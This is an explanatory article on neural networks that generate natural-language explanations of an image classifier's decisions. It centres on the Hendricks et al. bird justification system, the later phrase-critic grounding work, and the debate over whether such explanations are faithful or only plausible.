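# Neural networks that explain another network's internal features in human language

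## How a second network can put an image classifier's features into words

An explainer network is a neural network that takes the internal numbers of another network as its input and describes them in ordinary language. The other network, called the target network, is usually an image classifier, a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as the name of a bird. Classifiers don't give reasons for their labels, and a doctor or engineer deciding whether to trust a label can't interpret the numbers inside the network but can at least read and dispute a sentence. The technique grew out of automatic image captioning, which made rapid progress around 2014. Hendricks, Akata and colleagues applied it to a classifier of bird species in *Generating Visual Explanations* (2016), and other researchers have since extended it to language models. Researchers still disagree about when the resulting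 sentences count as explanations.

### From a photograph to a label

An image classifier receives a photograph of a goldfinch as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for the strength of red, green and blue. At 224 pixels a side, a common size for these networks, the photograph consists of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. The classifier sends them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its incoming numbers by stored weights, sums the products, applies a simple non-linear step (often setting negative results to zero) and passes the results on.

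A training algorithm sets the network's weights. It runs the network on many labelled pictures, measures how far the outputs are from the correct labels, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Nobody specifies what any layer should detect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, describes how Zeiler and Fergus examined a trained network in 2014 and found that its early layers detected edges while deeper ones responded to more complex patterns.

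Near its end, ResNet-50, a widely used classifier design, holds a 7 × 7 grid, a very coarse map of the picture, with 2,048 numbers in each cell. Averaging over the 49 cells leaves a single list of 2,048 numbers, called the feature vector. Its entries are the photograph's features, or activations. The last layer turns these features into 1,000 scores, one for each class. Each score, called a logit, is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. The figures here follow *Identification of Star Clusters in M31 from PAndAS Images* (2025), an astronomy paper that applies ResNet-50 to telescope images.

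The softmax formula converts logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results for all classes. If there were only three classes, and the goldfinch photograph had logits of 5 for goldfinch, 3 for brambling and 1 for robin, the probabilities would be 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The label is the class with the highest logit, here goldfinch.

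Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, write such a classifier as an encoder *f*, which turns an image into features, followed by a head *g*, which turns those features into logits. Because the head receives only the features, anything in the image that affects the label must do so through those 2,048 numbers, which makes them the obvious place to look for an explanation.

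The classifier's features are unreadable. The 1,317th feature of a goldfinch picture may be 0.42, but nothing in the network records what that feature stands for. Researchers have tried collecting the pictures that make a feature large and looking for a common theme. Barez and colleagues describe the usual obstacle, which is that a single neuron, the unit that computes one feature, often responds strongly to several concepts that people see as unrelated. A concept such as yellowness may also correspond to a pattern across many features, with no single feature devoted to it. Some of what a network has learned may have no natural description in any human vocabulary.

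### Training a network to write the sentence

The builder of an explainer first freezes the classifier, keeping all its weights fixed from then on. If training the explainer also changed the classifier, the explainer's sentences would describe a different network from the one people wanted to understand.

The caption pairs come next, each an image with a sentence that a person wrote about it. Reed, Akata and colleagues (2016) collected the standard set for birds in *Learning Deep Representations of Fine-Grained Visual Descriptions*. They paid online workers to write ten sentences for each of 11,788 photographs covering 200 species. Workers had to describe only visual appearance, in at least ten words, without naming the species or mentioning the background or what the bird was doing. A diagram of bird anatomy helped non-experts identify the parts. One typical caption mentions brown and white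 stripes over the body and a brown tail that sticks up. Reed and colleagues wanted the sentences for matching text to pictures of unfamiliar species, and they did not ask workers to explain why a bird belonged to its species or why a classifier had put it there.

The explainer then learns to predict these sentences one word at a time. It takes a photograph's feature vector and a start marker, and gives a probability to every word in its vocabulary. During training, it then receives the word the person wrote and gives probabilities for the next one, and so on until the end marker. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of the whole sentence is the product of the probabilities given to the words the person wrote, each conditional on the features and the preceding words.

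The quantity that training lowers is the cross-entropy loss, the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities given to the correct words:

loss = −ln *p*(word 1) − ln *p*(word 2) − ln *p*(word 3) − …

Suppose the person wrote "small yellow bird", and the explainer gave "small" a probability of 0.5, "yellow" 0.25 and "bird" 0.8. The three loss terms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, which add up to about 2.30. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.1, and −ln(0.1) is also about 2.30. Most of the loss comes from "yellow". If adjusting the explainer's weights raises the probability of "yellow" to 0.5, the loss falls to −ln(0.2), about 1.61.

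In a collection of bird captions, the second network can easily predict the word "bird" without using the classifier's features. To predict "yellow" consistently better than the general frequency of colour words would allow, it must extract the colour from the feature vector, because the next photograph may show a brown bird. Training on many thousands of captions teaches the network to connect features to words in this way. It learns these connections only where the features help predict what people write, and it can produce words that are predictable from the language alone without any support from the picture.

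After training, the explainer has no human sentence to supply the earlier words, so it builds on the words it has already chosen. It can pick the most likely word at each step, or keep several promising partial sentences and choose the best at the end.

### The captioning ancestry

These methods were used to caption images before they were used to explain networks. Early captioning systems detected objects and inserted their names into templates. In *Show and Tell*, Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2014) adapted a better method from machine translation, where one network compressed a sentence into a vector and another wrote the translation from it. They replaced the first network with an image classifier. The second was a recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step and carries a memory vector from each step to the next. It received the image only once, at the start, because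 supplying it again at every word made the results worse. They also left the classifier's pre-trained weights unchanged because changing them made the captions worse.

The results were an early warning that agreement with human wording can be a poor measure of a caption's quality. On a large photograph collection, the system scored 27.7 on BLEU-4, which counts short runs of words shared with human captions, while captions written by people scored 21.7. But on a smaller collection, human raters gave the system's captions an average of 2.37 on a scale from 1 to 4, and the human captions 3.89. Vinyals and colleagues also found that 80% of the system's top-ranked captions appeared word for word in its training set.

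Later systems kept the same plan but replaced recurrent networks with transformers, the design behind today's language models. In a transformer, each position in a text can draw directly on every earlier position, rather than relying on a single running memory. With good language models available, builders don't need to train a sentence writer at all. For example, *DeVil* (Dani, Rio-Torto and colleagues, 2023) freezes both the classifier and a language model and trains only a small translator between them.

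The other important newcomer was CLIP, a model that places images and text in one shared space. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, first tried predicting the exact words of captions, but progress was slow because people may write almost anything next to a picture. They switched to an easier task, in which an image encoder and a text encoder receive a batch of images and their texts and learn to produce vectors that point in similar directions for true pairs and in different directions for mismatched ones. Once CLIP has trained on 400 million pairs from the internet, the closeness of an image vector to a phrase vector is a usable measure of how well the phrase fits the picture. Encoders of this type now feed large language models that answer questions about images, as de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026) describe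 in *Decoder-as-a-Probe*.

### Three questions for one sentence

A captioner and an explainer can be the same network with the same weights, but people make different claims about the output. Vinyals and colleagues offered their sentences as descriptions of photographs. Anyone who offers "a small yellow bird with black wings" as an explanation of the label "goldfinch" is making a claim about the classifier, either that its features encode yellowness and black wings or that these properties drove its decision. The properties present in the image, those the features encode, and those that drove the decision need not be the same.

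*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) shows that a classifier's features can contain information that its last layer underuses. The researchers trained a classifier to tell waterbirds from landbirds in composite pictures, made by placing birds from the photographs that Reed's workers described onto scenes of land or water. The scene matched the bird in 95% of the training pictures, and the classifier came to rely on it. Its accuracy was 73.8% on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. For a classifier trained without any mismatches, that figure was 38.4%. Yet both classifiers scored about 94% when the researchers replaced the scenes with plain grey. The features did contain the information about the bird, but the last layer had given too much weight to the background. Retraining only that layer,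 on pictures where the scene no longer predicted the type of bird, recovered most of the lost accuracy.

Such a classifier may label a waterbird a landbird because the background is a forest, even though its features encode a good deal about the waterbird. An explainer trained on Reed's captions would probably describe the bill and plumage but not the forest, because the workers who wrote the captions were told to leave out backgrounds. That description would still have a low caption loss.

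This problem is general because the loss compares the explainer's words with a person's words and doesn't include the classifier's label or logits. Retraining the last layer, as Kirichenko and colleagues did, changes many of the classifier's decisions, but an explainer that reads only the feature vector still produces the same sentences. Its text therefore cannot describe what drove the decision both before and after retraining. Yamauchi and colleagues raise a related objection to methods that choose phrases by their CLIP similarity to the picture. For a photograph of a brambling, two such methods returned "feeding on ground" and "birdseed", which fit the scene but would fit many other birds equally well.

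### Encoded and used, faithful and plausible

Researchers who study language models distinguish between information that a network encodes and information that it uses. Information is encoded if someone can recover it from the network's features, and used if changing it changes the network's decision. The usual test for encoding is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from the features of a frozen network. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) also tried to test use. They took BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context, erased one kind of grammatical information at a time from its features, and measured how well it still predicted words.

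Erasing information about fine-grained parts of speech cut BERT's word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%. Erasing the same number of randomly chosen directions cut it only to 56.5%, so most of the harm came from losing that particular information. A probe identified the beginnings of phrases with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the more common answer, but erasing this information left word-prediction accuracy at about 94%. The later layers therefore did not seem to use it. Barez and colleagues caution that a network may hold the same information in a second form, so unchanged behaviour does not prove that the information goes unused.

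An explainer is in effect a complex probe that outputs a sentence. Its success is evidence that the features encode the information it describes. To test whether the classifier uses that information, researchers have to change the features and see whether the classifier's output changes.

The other distinction is between plausible and faithful explanations. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. For explainer networks, it makes sense to widen "faithful" slightly to cover any statement that is true of what the target network encodes or does. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a text generator trained on explanations that people wrote, since such training favours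 plausibility but does not guarantee faithfulness. They imagine a judge who relies on a persuasive but unfaithful account of why a model expects a defendant to reoffend, and suggest that this may be the worst possible outcome. Asking readers to rate the explanations does not solve the problem, because people who could tell whether an account of the model was true would not need the account. Jacovi and Goldberg would rather measure faithfulness by degrees than demand it outright, but the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats how to measure it as an open problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results.

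Researchers who build explainer networks hold four views of what makes a good explanation. Some require only that it justify the decision by pointing to visible evidence that fits the label, whether or not the classifier used that evidence. Others want it to translate what the features encode. A third group is stricter and accepts only text that names what influenced the decision. A fourth group asks whether another network could rebuild the features from the text alone.

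## Sentences that justify a bird classifier's decision

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a waterbird "western grebe" and its user asks why. Hendricks and colleagues distinguish two kinds of answer. An introspection explanation describes how the network reached its output, for example that filter 2, one of its pattern detectors, had a high activation. A justification cites visible evidence that fits the label, for example that the bird has red eyes. The researchers built a system that gives justifications. People who know nothing about computer vision can't do much with a report on filters, but they can check the bird's eyes in the photograph.

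### The case for justification

The preference for justification goes back to expert systems, which reasoned with hand-written rules. According to the literature review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), many early expert systems simply put the rules they had applied into words. This proved inadequate, so developers began to supply arguments for why a decision was reasonable. Some researchers argued that these arguments made people more willing to adopt the systems.

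Hendricks's team took the idea from a 2014 workshop paper on "justification narratives" by Or Biran and Kathleen McKeown. In *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions* (2017), the same pair argue that showing users the inside of a model often worked when the model was a set of rules. Most modern models are too complex and numerical for that, even for users who are experts on the subject of the prediction. These users need a story about the evidence that led to the prediction.

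Biran and McKeown compute the justification from the classifier's weights. Their method applies to linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a learned weight and add up the products. Each product is that feature's effect on the prediction. A feature's importance is its expected effect, which they estimate by multiplying its weight by its average value in the predicted class. A feature with high importance and a high positive effect counts as normal evidence. One with high importance but a low effect counts as missing evidence, and readers may want to know that the classifier reached its conclusion without one of its usual grounds. The method uses templates to turn these roles into sentences.

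Biran and McKeown tried the method on a classifier that predicted whether share prices would rise. When people saw only the prediction, 57% of the shares they chose to buy went up, compared with 65% when they also read a justification. People agreed with the classifier slightly less often with a justification, which Biran and McKeown take as a sign that the justifications helped people notice its mistakes.

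Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, defend justification on philosophical grounds. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of an act whether or not they moved anyone. An appeal judge asks whether the reasons in the trial judge's written opinion are sound, not what really moved the trial judge, who may be a former prosecutor with a bias towards the police. People also trust paracetamol although researchers don't fully understand how it relieves pain. Babic and colleagues think that methods meant to give a complex model's motivating reasons are bound to fail, and that it is better to offer only normative ones.

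By this argument, a red eye would be a good reason to call the bird a western grebe, whatever happened inside the classifier. The argument is strong if the reader wants to know whether the label is correct, but much weaker if the reader wants to know whether to trust the classifier with the next photograph. A classifier that relied on the water in the background would be right about this bird but might be wrong about a grebe on its nest. Babic and colleagues probably would not accept an explainer network as a source of justifications. They are mainly concerned with decisions such as who receives a donated kidney, where a justification is a piece of moral reasoning, and they are sceptical of leaving that reasoning to a machine.

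Other researchers object to calling such sentences explanations. According to Miller (2017) in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a justification gives reasons why a decision is good and need not describe the process that produced it. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, would reserve the word "explanation" for the actual reasons for a decision. They criticise explainers that have no access to the model beyond the single prediction. *Learning Decision Trees Recurrently Through Communication* (2019) calls such sentences "post-hoc rationalizations", but adds that people justify their behaviour to one another similarly. The 2019 literature review warns that justification can turn into persuasion.

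### Descriptions, definitions and explanations

Hendricks and colleagues set two conditions for a good justification. It must be true of the particular photograph, which they call image relevance, and it must mention what sets the species apart, which they call class relevance.

"Generating Visual Explanations" distinguishes explanations from descriptions and definitions. A description fits the photograph but need not identify the species. "A large bird with a white neck and a black back" may be true of the grebe in the photograph, but it would also fit a Laysan albatross. A definition lists the typical marks of a species, so it is the same for every photograph of that species and may mention marks that a particular bird does not show. An explanation selects marks that are both visible in the photograph and useful for telling the species apart, such as the grebe's long white neck, pointed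 yellow beak and red eye.

### How the system writes a sentence

The system starts with an existing bird classifier that identifies the species correctly 84% of the time. The explainer takes 8,192 features from the classifier's second-to-last layer.

Two LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network, generate the text. At each step, the first receives the previous word and passes its output to the second. The second combines this output with the 8,192 features and the classifier's predicted species to compute a probability for each possible next word. The system then samples the next word from these probabilities.

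The explainer receives the predicted species as a list of numbers. To obtain it, the team trained a separate network to write captions for the photographs, then averaged that network's memory vectors over the sentences for each species. Each list is in effect a summary of how people describe the species. The team expected that it could help when the photograph was unclear, for example when the explainer could not tell whether a red patch was an eye or an eyebrow. But it also allows the explainer to mention a red eye because birds of that species usually have one, even if the features provide little evidence for it.

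The training sentences came from Reed and colleagues, who collected ten for each photograph, although Hendricks and colleagues report five. The main practical advantage is that nobody has to write explanations. According to XAITK's toolkit page *Natural Language Explanations for Fine-grained Image Classification*, the system could work with any collection of closely related classes whose images have ordinary descriptions.

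The finished text begins with a template phrase, such as "This is a Kentucky warbler because", and the trained network writes only what follows. The template supplies the word "because", which makes the sentence sound like an explanation.

### Rewarding sentences that identify the species

Training combines two aims. The first is to predict the words that people wrote, as in ordinary captioning. The relevance loss measures how far the explainer falls short of this:

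*L*_R = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*(next word | earlier words, *I*, *C*)

Here *I* is the image, *C* is the species, and the sum runs over every word of the *N* sentences in a training batch. The paper omits the minus sign, which must be a slip, because lowering the quantity as printed would make the human sentences less probable. The team's follow-up paper, *Grounding Visual Explanations* (2018), describes this loss as the standard cross-entropy loss.

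The relevance loss does not favour details that distinguish one species from another. To encourage such details, Hendricks and colleagues trained a sentence classifier, a small recurrent network that reads a sentence without seeing the photograph and predicts the species. They froze this network and used its output as a reward. If the explainer writes a sentence *s*, the reward is

*R*(*s*) = *p*(*C* | *s*)

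which is the probability that the sentence classifier gives to the true species. The full quantity to minimise is

*L* = *L*_R − λ E[*R*(*s*)]

where E[*R*(*s*)] is the average reward over all the sentences the explainer might write, weighted by their probabilities, and λ sets how much the reward counts.

This average is hard to improve by the usual method of adjusting each weight according to the slope of the loss. There are far too many possible sentences to add up, and a single sampled sentence has no usable slope, since a tiny change in a weight either leaves its words unchanged or abruptly replaces one of them.

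The team used REINFORCE, a standard technique for training a network by trial and reward. It starts by writing the average out as a sum over sentences, Σ *p*(*s*) *R*(*s*). The frozen sentence classifier does not depend on the explainer's weights, so only *p*(*s*) changes with them, and the slope of the sum is Σ *R*(*s*) ∇*p*(*s*). The symbol ∇ stands for the slope with respect to the explainer's weights. By the rule for differentiating logarithms, ∇*p*(*s*) equals *p*(*s*) ∇ln *p*(*s*). Substituting this gives

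∇E[*R*(*s*)] = Σ *p*(*s*) *R*(*s*) ∇ln *p*(*s*) = E[*R*(*s*) ∇ln *p*(*s*)]

The result is again an average over the explainer's sentences, so a few samples are enough to estimate it. For one sampled sentence *s*, the estimated slope of the whole objective is ∇*L*_R − λ*R*(*s*) ∇ln *p*(*s*).

A simplified example shows what one update does. The bronzed cowbird is a black bird with red eyes. Suppose the explainer has written "this is a black bird with a" and can finish with either "red eye" or "short bill". The probability of "red eye" is 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)), where *z* is a single adjustable number. *z* is currently 0, so each ending has a probability of 0.5. The sentence classifier gives the true species a probability of 0.6 if the sentence ends with "red eye" and 0.1 if it ends with "short bill".

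At *z* = 0, raising *z* increases ln *p*(red eye) at a rate of 0.5 and decreases ln *p*(short bill) at the same rate. If the explainer samples each sentence once, "red eye" contributes 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and "short bill" contributes 0.1 × (−0.5) = −0.05. Each contribution makes its own sentence more likely, but the one for "red eye" is six times as large because its reward is six times as large. The average contribution is 0.125, so with λ and the step size both set to 1, and ignoring the relevance loss, *z* rises from 0 to 0.125 and the probability of "red eye" rises from 0.5 to about 0.53.

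The relevance loss trains the explainer to match what people wrote. If three in ten captions mentioned the red eye and the other seven mentioned the bill, that loss alone would lead the explainer to choose "red eye" 30% of the time. Adding the reward, again with λ = 1, raises this to about 42%. This increase is intended. As Hendricks and colleagues point out, the bronzed cowbird's red eyes are striking, but not everyone who described the bird mentioned them.

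The reward does not depend on the photograph, so a sentence about a red eye would earn the same 0.6 even if a branch hid the bird's head. The paper describes the sentence as an information bottleneck because it must carry enough information to identify the species. But the explainer already receives the predicted species as an input, so it can earn a high reward by listing typical marks that it never detected in the picture. Only the relevance loss ties the sentence to the photograph.

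### What each ingredient contributed

Hendricks and colleagues compared five models to separate the effects of the photograph, the species and the reward. The description model receives only the photograph, and the definition model receives only the species. Of the three explanation models, one lacks the reward, another lacks the species, and the full model uses the photograph, the species and the reward.

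Two standard scores measure how closely the sentences resemble what people wrote about the same photograph. METEOR counts matching words, including synonyms, while CIDEr counts matching runs of words and gives more credit for uncommon ones. To measure class relevance, the team calculated each sentence's CIDEr score against all the human sentences about a species and called this score class similarity. They also ranked all 200 species by class similarity and recorded the correct one's rank, where 1 is best. Two experienced bird watchers ranked the five models' sentences for 91 randomly chosen photographs from 1, the best explanation of the label, to 5.

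| Model | Inputs | Reward | METEOR | CIDEr | Class similarity | Class rank | Bird watchers' mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | species | no | 27.9 | 43.8 | 42.60 | 15.82 | 2.92 |
| Description | photograph | no | 27.7 | 42.0 | 35.30 | 24.43 | 3.11 |
| Explanation without reward | both | no | 28.1 | 44.7 | 40.86 | 17.69 | 2.97 |
| Explanation without species | photograph | yes | 28.8 | 51.9 | 43.61 | 19.80 | 3.22 |
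| Full explanation | both | yes | 29.2 | 56.7 | 52.25 | 13.12 | 2.78 |

The full model did best on every measure. Adding the reward raised CIDEr from 42.0 to 51.9 for models that receive only the photograph, and from 44.7 to 56.7 for those that also receive the species. These gains are a little surprising, because the reward ignores the photograph, while CIDEr measures how closely the sentences match what people wrote about it. One likely reason is that CIDEr gives more weight to uncommon phrases, which tend to be the ones that identify a species.

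The sentence classifier's accuracy shows how strongly the reward affected the text. The classifier identified the species from 22% of the human sentences it had not seen before, compared with 0.5% for random guessing among 200 species. Its accuracy was 22.32% on the description model's sentences and 59.13% on the full model's. But Reed and colleagues did not tell the people who wrote the captions the species, whereas the full model received the predicted species as an input and was trained to raise this classifier's score. Hendricks and colleagues therefore call the score an unfair measure and rely on class similarity and class rank.

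Some of the paper's examples show the full model responding to the photograph. The definition model's sentence for downy woodpeckers always includes a red spot on the head. In a pair of photographs where only one bird has the spot, the full model's sentence includes it for that bird and omits it for the other. However, these are selected examples, and the paper does not count how often this happens.

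In another test, five online workers read a sentence and chose which of two photographs it belonged to. At least four of the five chose correctly for 56% of 200 photographs when they read the full model's sentence, and for 52% when they read the description model's. The difference is eight photographs and could easily be due to chance. The test did not include the definition model.

### A model that never sees the photograph

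The only information the definition model receives about a photograph is the species name, so it writes the same sentence for every goldfinch, even one whose wings are out of view. Yet the bird watchers gave it a mean rank of 2.92, second only to the full model's 2.78. The text of the March 2016 preprint by Hendricks and colleagues lists the description model as second, but the preprint's table lists it as fourth, at 3.11. The published version corrects the text.

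The bird watchers' preferences were weak. The mean ranks of five items must average 3, so the full model ranked only 0.22 better than the middle. It led the definition model by 0.14, but if both bird watchers had ranked all 91 sets at random, the gap between any two models would have had a standard error of about 0.17. The ranking is therefore not good evidence that experts found the sentences better explanations when the model had seen the photograph. All three models that received the species did better than the two that did not, though these differences were also small.

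The definition model also scored better than the description model on every automatic measure, including the two that compare a sentence with what people wrote about the same photograph. The preprint calls this surprising. One explanation is that birds of the same species look similar, so a good account of the species usually fits the individual. The description model has to extract every detail from the features, and it often gets one wrong.

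For the published version, Hendricks and colleagues also trained a definition model with the reward. The reward raised its CIDEr score to 51.7 and its class similarity to 48.8, and slightly improved its class rank to 15.5. The full model had a higher CIDEr score, 56.7, so the photograph does contribute something. But the definition model with the reward, which sees no photograph, achieved about two thirds of the full model's CIDEr gain over the description model, which scored 42.0.

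Freiesleben and König object to explainers like the definition model, which has no access to the classifier beyond its label. Someone who wants only a justification could fairly reply that this does not matter. A bird watcher who names a bird and then cites the marks in a field guide has justified the identification, and few people would ask what happened in the bird watcher's brain. But this reply leaves very little for the explainer network to do. If a standard text about the species is almost as good, the system could print the field guide entry for each label and would hardly need the classifier's 8,192 features for the explanation.

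A blind baseline of this kind is still useful for current systems because it measures how much of an answer comes from language alone, which a fluent sentence does not reveal. *When Visual Signals Mislead* (2026) notes that vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, can keep a good part of their accuracy on some benchmarks without the images. The researchers asked models about colours and materials in photographs, then repeated each question with a plain grey image. A model's leaning towards a colour word when given only the grey image was moderately correlated (0.42) with how often it wrongly reported that colour in real photographs. For materials there was almost no correlation (0.03), and the researchers concluded that habits of language do not explain most such errors.

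The standard set by Hendricks's team is also still used, now as an instruction to a general model. *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (2026) prompts multimodal models to classify an image and give an explanation "grounded only in observable visual evidence". One version of the prompt asks for a short list of visible features and forbids causal explanations.

### Explaining the wrong label

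For the preprint, Hendricks and colleagues gave the explainer photographs of a Baltimore oriole, a cliff swallow and a painted bunting, and paired each one with both correct and incorrect species labels. When they labelled the oriole or the swallow as a painted bunting, which is a brightly coloured bird, the explainer mentioned colours that the bird in the photograph did not have. For instance, it described the oriole as a colourful bird with a red belly, a green head and a yellow throat.

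They note that red and yellow are at least close to the oriole's yellow-orange and suggest that the photograph still influenced the sentence. The evidence for this is mixed. When the explainer received the bunting label with the other two photographs, it produced exactly the same sentence for one but described a red belly and a blue head for the other, so the photograph did make some difference.

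The published version examines mistakes that the classifier made itself. In one case, the classifier mistook a Laysan albatross for a cactus wren. The explainer described a brown and white spotted bird with a long pointed beak, which is close to the definition model's description of a cactus wren as having a brown body, black spotted feathers and a long thin beak. For an albatross that the classifier labelled correctly, the explainer mentioned a white head and breast and a long hooked bill. In another case, the classifier mistook an Acadian flycatcher for an orange-crowned warbler, and the explainer called it a small yellow bird. The definition model's text for the flycatcher describes a brown bird with white on its chest.

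According to Hendricks and colleagues, the sentences for wrong labels often mention features that the photograph and the wrong species share. This is expected, because training rewards sentences that best support whichever species the explainer is given. It is also a serious weakness for the lay readers the system is supposed to help. An expert may notice that the albatross lacks a wren's spots, but someone who knows neither bird will see the long beak that the sentence mentions and have one more reason to believe the wrong label.

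Comparing the sentence with the picture can reveal mistaken details, and the team's follow-up system added a network that checks individual phrases this way. But the check would not expose a sentence that mentions only true details in support of a wrong label.

### The missing test of the classifier

The training sentences could not have taught the explainer why the classifier chose a label, because the people who wrote them were only describing birds. Hendricks and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that many of the descriptions contain distinguishing details. They cite a sentence about a mostly black bird with some red and yellow in its wing, which the sentence classifier assigned to the red-winged blackbird with a probability of 0.99. This supports the claim that the explainer can learn what distinguishes a species, but the details that distinguish it for a person may differ from those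 the classifier responds to.

None of the tests checks whether the explainer's sentences describe what the classifier actually used. METEOR, CIDEr and the class measures compare the sentences with human sentences, and the bird watchers compared them with their own knowledge of birds. The scores would be the same if the classifier had recognised the western grebe by the water around it and the explainer had written about its red eye.

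A direct test would be to paint the grebe's eye brown in the photograph and see whether the classifier became less confident. If its confidence did not change, the classifier probably did not rely on the red eye, even though the eye is a good reason to call the bird a grebe. The paper reports no such experiment. Later researchers have criticised explanations of this sort as unfaithful, and *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) requires the text to be based on the features critical to the decision.

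Hendricks and colleagues defined an explanation as an account of why a decision is consistent with the visible evidence. They left explanations of the internal mechanism to future systems that would look "deeper" into networks.

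## Checking that the explanation is true of the image

Some of the bird explainer's sentences were false, which is a more basic fault than its failure to describe how the classifier worked. In *Grounding Visual Explanations (Extended Abstract)*, Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2017) describe a photograph of a pigeon guillemot whose black beak their 2016 system called orange. They attribute such errors to requiring the explainer to give details that identify the species, which can lead it to mention a typical mark that the pictured bird lacks. The orange beak is an odd example of this, because the species normally has a black one, and the explainer may simply have misread the picture. The team feared that users would lose trust in the system because of such explanations.

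### Locating each phrase in the photograph

*Grounding Visual Explanations* (2018) gives the full account of the repair. It keeps the 2016 explainer and adds a check on its output. The explainer samples 100 sentences for each photograph. A simple program then cuts each sentence into attribute phrases by looking for two patterns: adjectives followed by a noun, as in "red beak", and a noun followed by a verb and an adjective, as in "bird is black".

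A grounding model, a network that finds the part of an image a phrase refers to, then looks for each phrase in the photograph. It compares the phrase with many candidate rectangles and returns the best match and its score. The team used an existing model trained on Visual Genome, a large collection of images with detailed labels, so nobody had to draw rectangles on the bird photographs.

The grounding model's scores are unreliable on their own. A correctly located "yellow belly" may score much lower than a correctly located "yellow eye", because a belly has a less definite shape. When the team chose the sentence with the highest average score, an eared grebe was described as having both a white eye and a red eye.

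They therefore trained another network, the phrase critic, to judge the sentence as a whole. Its input is a list of the sentence's phrases, each with the image features of its rectangle and its matching score. An LSTM encodes this list, and a small two-layer network turns the result into one number, the relevance score *S*_r.

The critic does not check grammar, so it would give a high score to "a bird with a long neck, long neck, and red beak" if the bird had a long neck and a red beak. The system therefore discards any sentence whose log-probability under the explainer is below −5 (a probability of about 0.7%), then keeps the remaining sentence with the highest *S*_r.

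### Training the critic on altered captions

To train the critic, the team needed false sentences as well as true ones. Captions borrowed from other photographs worked badly. Some described such a different bird that they taught the critic little, and others happened to fit both birds. The team instead altered true captions by changing a colour, a size or a body part, so that a red head might become a black head. They made ten false sentences for each photograph and paired each with a true one. The loss for a pair is

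*L*_rank = max(0, *S*_false − *S*_true + 1)

This is zero once the true sentence scores at least one point more than the false one. Until then, training pushes the two scores apart.

The paper illustrates the ranking with a photograph of a cardinal and two candidate sentences:

| Candidate | Phrases to locate | Critic's score |
|---|---|---|
| This red bird has a red beak and a black face | red bird, red beak, black face | 2.05 |
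| This red bird has a black beak and a black face | red bird, black beak, black face | 1.02 |

The candidates differ only in the colour of the beak, and the system keeps the first. If they had been a training pair, the loss would have been max(0, 1.02 − 2.05 + 1) = max(0, −0.03) = 0, so training on them would not have changed the critic. If the false sentence had scored 1.50 instead of 1.02, the loss would have been 0.45.

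This training assumes that an altered phrase is false. That is reasonable when only the colour changes, since a red beak can't also be black. But the team sometimes changed the body part, turning "yellow belly" into "yellow beak", and plenty of birds have both. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (Rayeed, Ma and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem in a benchmark that turns the same bird photographs into multiple-choice questions. The wrong options are real traits of other birds, excluding any that also fit the bird in the picture.

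### How much the check helped

The team asked online workers whether the phrases in the chosen sentences matched the birds in 2,000 photographs. A judgement counted if at least two of three workers agreed.

| How the system chose the sentence | Correct phrases | Sentences with every phrase correct |
|---|---|---|
| Explainer's probability only | 76.64% | 52.10% |
| Average grounding score | 76.32% | 49.85% |
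| Phrase critic | 77.96% | 61.97% |

The paper's text gives slightly different figures for the share of fully correct sentences: 59.67% with the critic and 51.49% with the explainer alone. Either way, the critic raised this share by eight to ten percentage points while hardly changing the share of correct phrases. The team suggests that this is because the critic learned to compare whole sentences. A preference for sentences with fewer phrases could have the same effect, since any phrase may be wrong. About two in five of the sentences the critic chose still contained an error. For example, it accepted "red beak" for a bird holding a red fruit in its black beak.

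The critic did much better on FOIL, a collection of captions for everyday photographs in which some captions contain one wrong word. After training on FOIL examples, it distinguished true captions from false ones with 87.00% accuracy, compared with 64.14% for the best earlier system. To find the wrong word, the team removed each word in turn and picked the one whose removal raised the score most. This method found the wrong word 73.72% of the time.

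General vision-language models have since taken over both the writing and the checking. He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Believing without Seeing*, have a language model turn an explanation into yes-or-no questions about visual details, which a vision-language model answers from the image. The share of "yes" answers is the explanation's visual fidelity. A second score, contrastiveness, measures how well the explanation rules out other answers:

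contrastiveness = *p*(explanation implies the chosen answer) / Σ *p*(explanation implies each possible answer)

In their example, a model wrongly answers that an afternoon photograph shows noon, citing the shadows and a clock but not the time on the clock. Half of the details in the explanation pass the check, so visual fidelity is 0.50. The explanation implies "noon" with a probability of 0.98, but it also implies "afternoon" with a probability of 0.72, which lowers contrastiveness to 0.57. The two scores correspond closely to the image relevance and class relevance that the bird researchers asked for in 2016. Across three models and three benchmarks, the product of the scores was on average 0.161 higher for right answers than for wrong ones. For the best of three older measures, which ignore the image, the difference was 0.100.

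A modern checker can still misjudge a bird's appearance. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2025) reports that InternVL3, an open-weight vision-language model, correctly identified about 47% of colour attributes, 50% of patterns and 31% of shapes in the photographs used for the phrase critic.

### Why the bird is not a scarlet tanager

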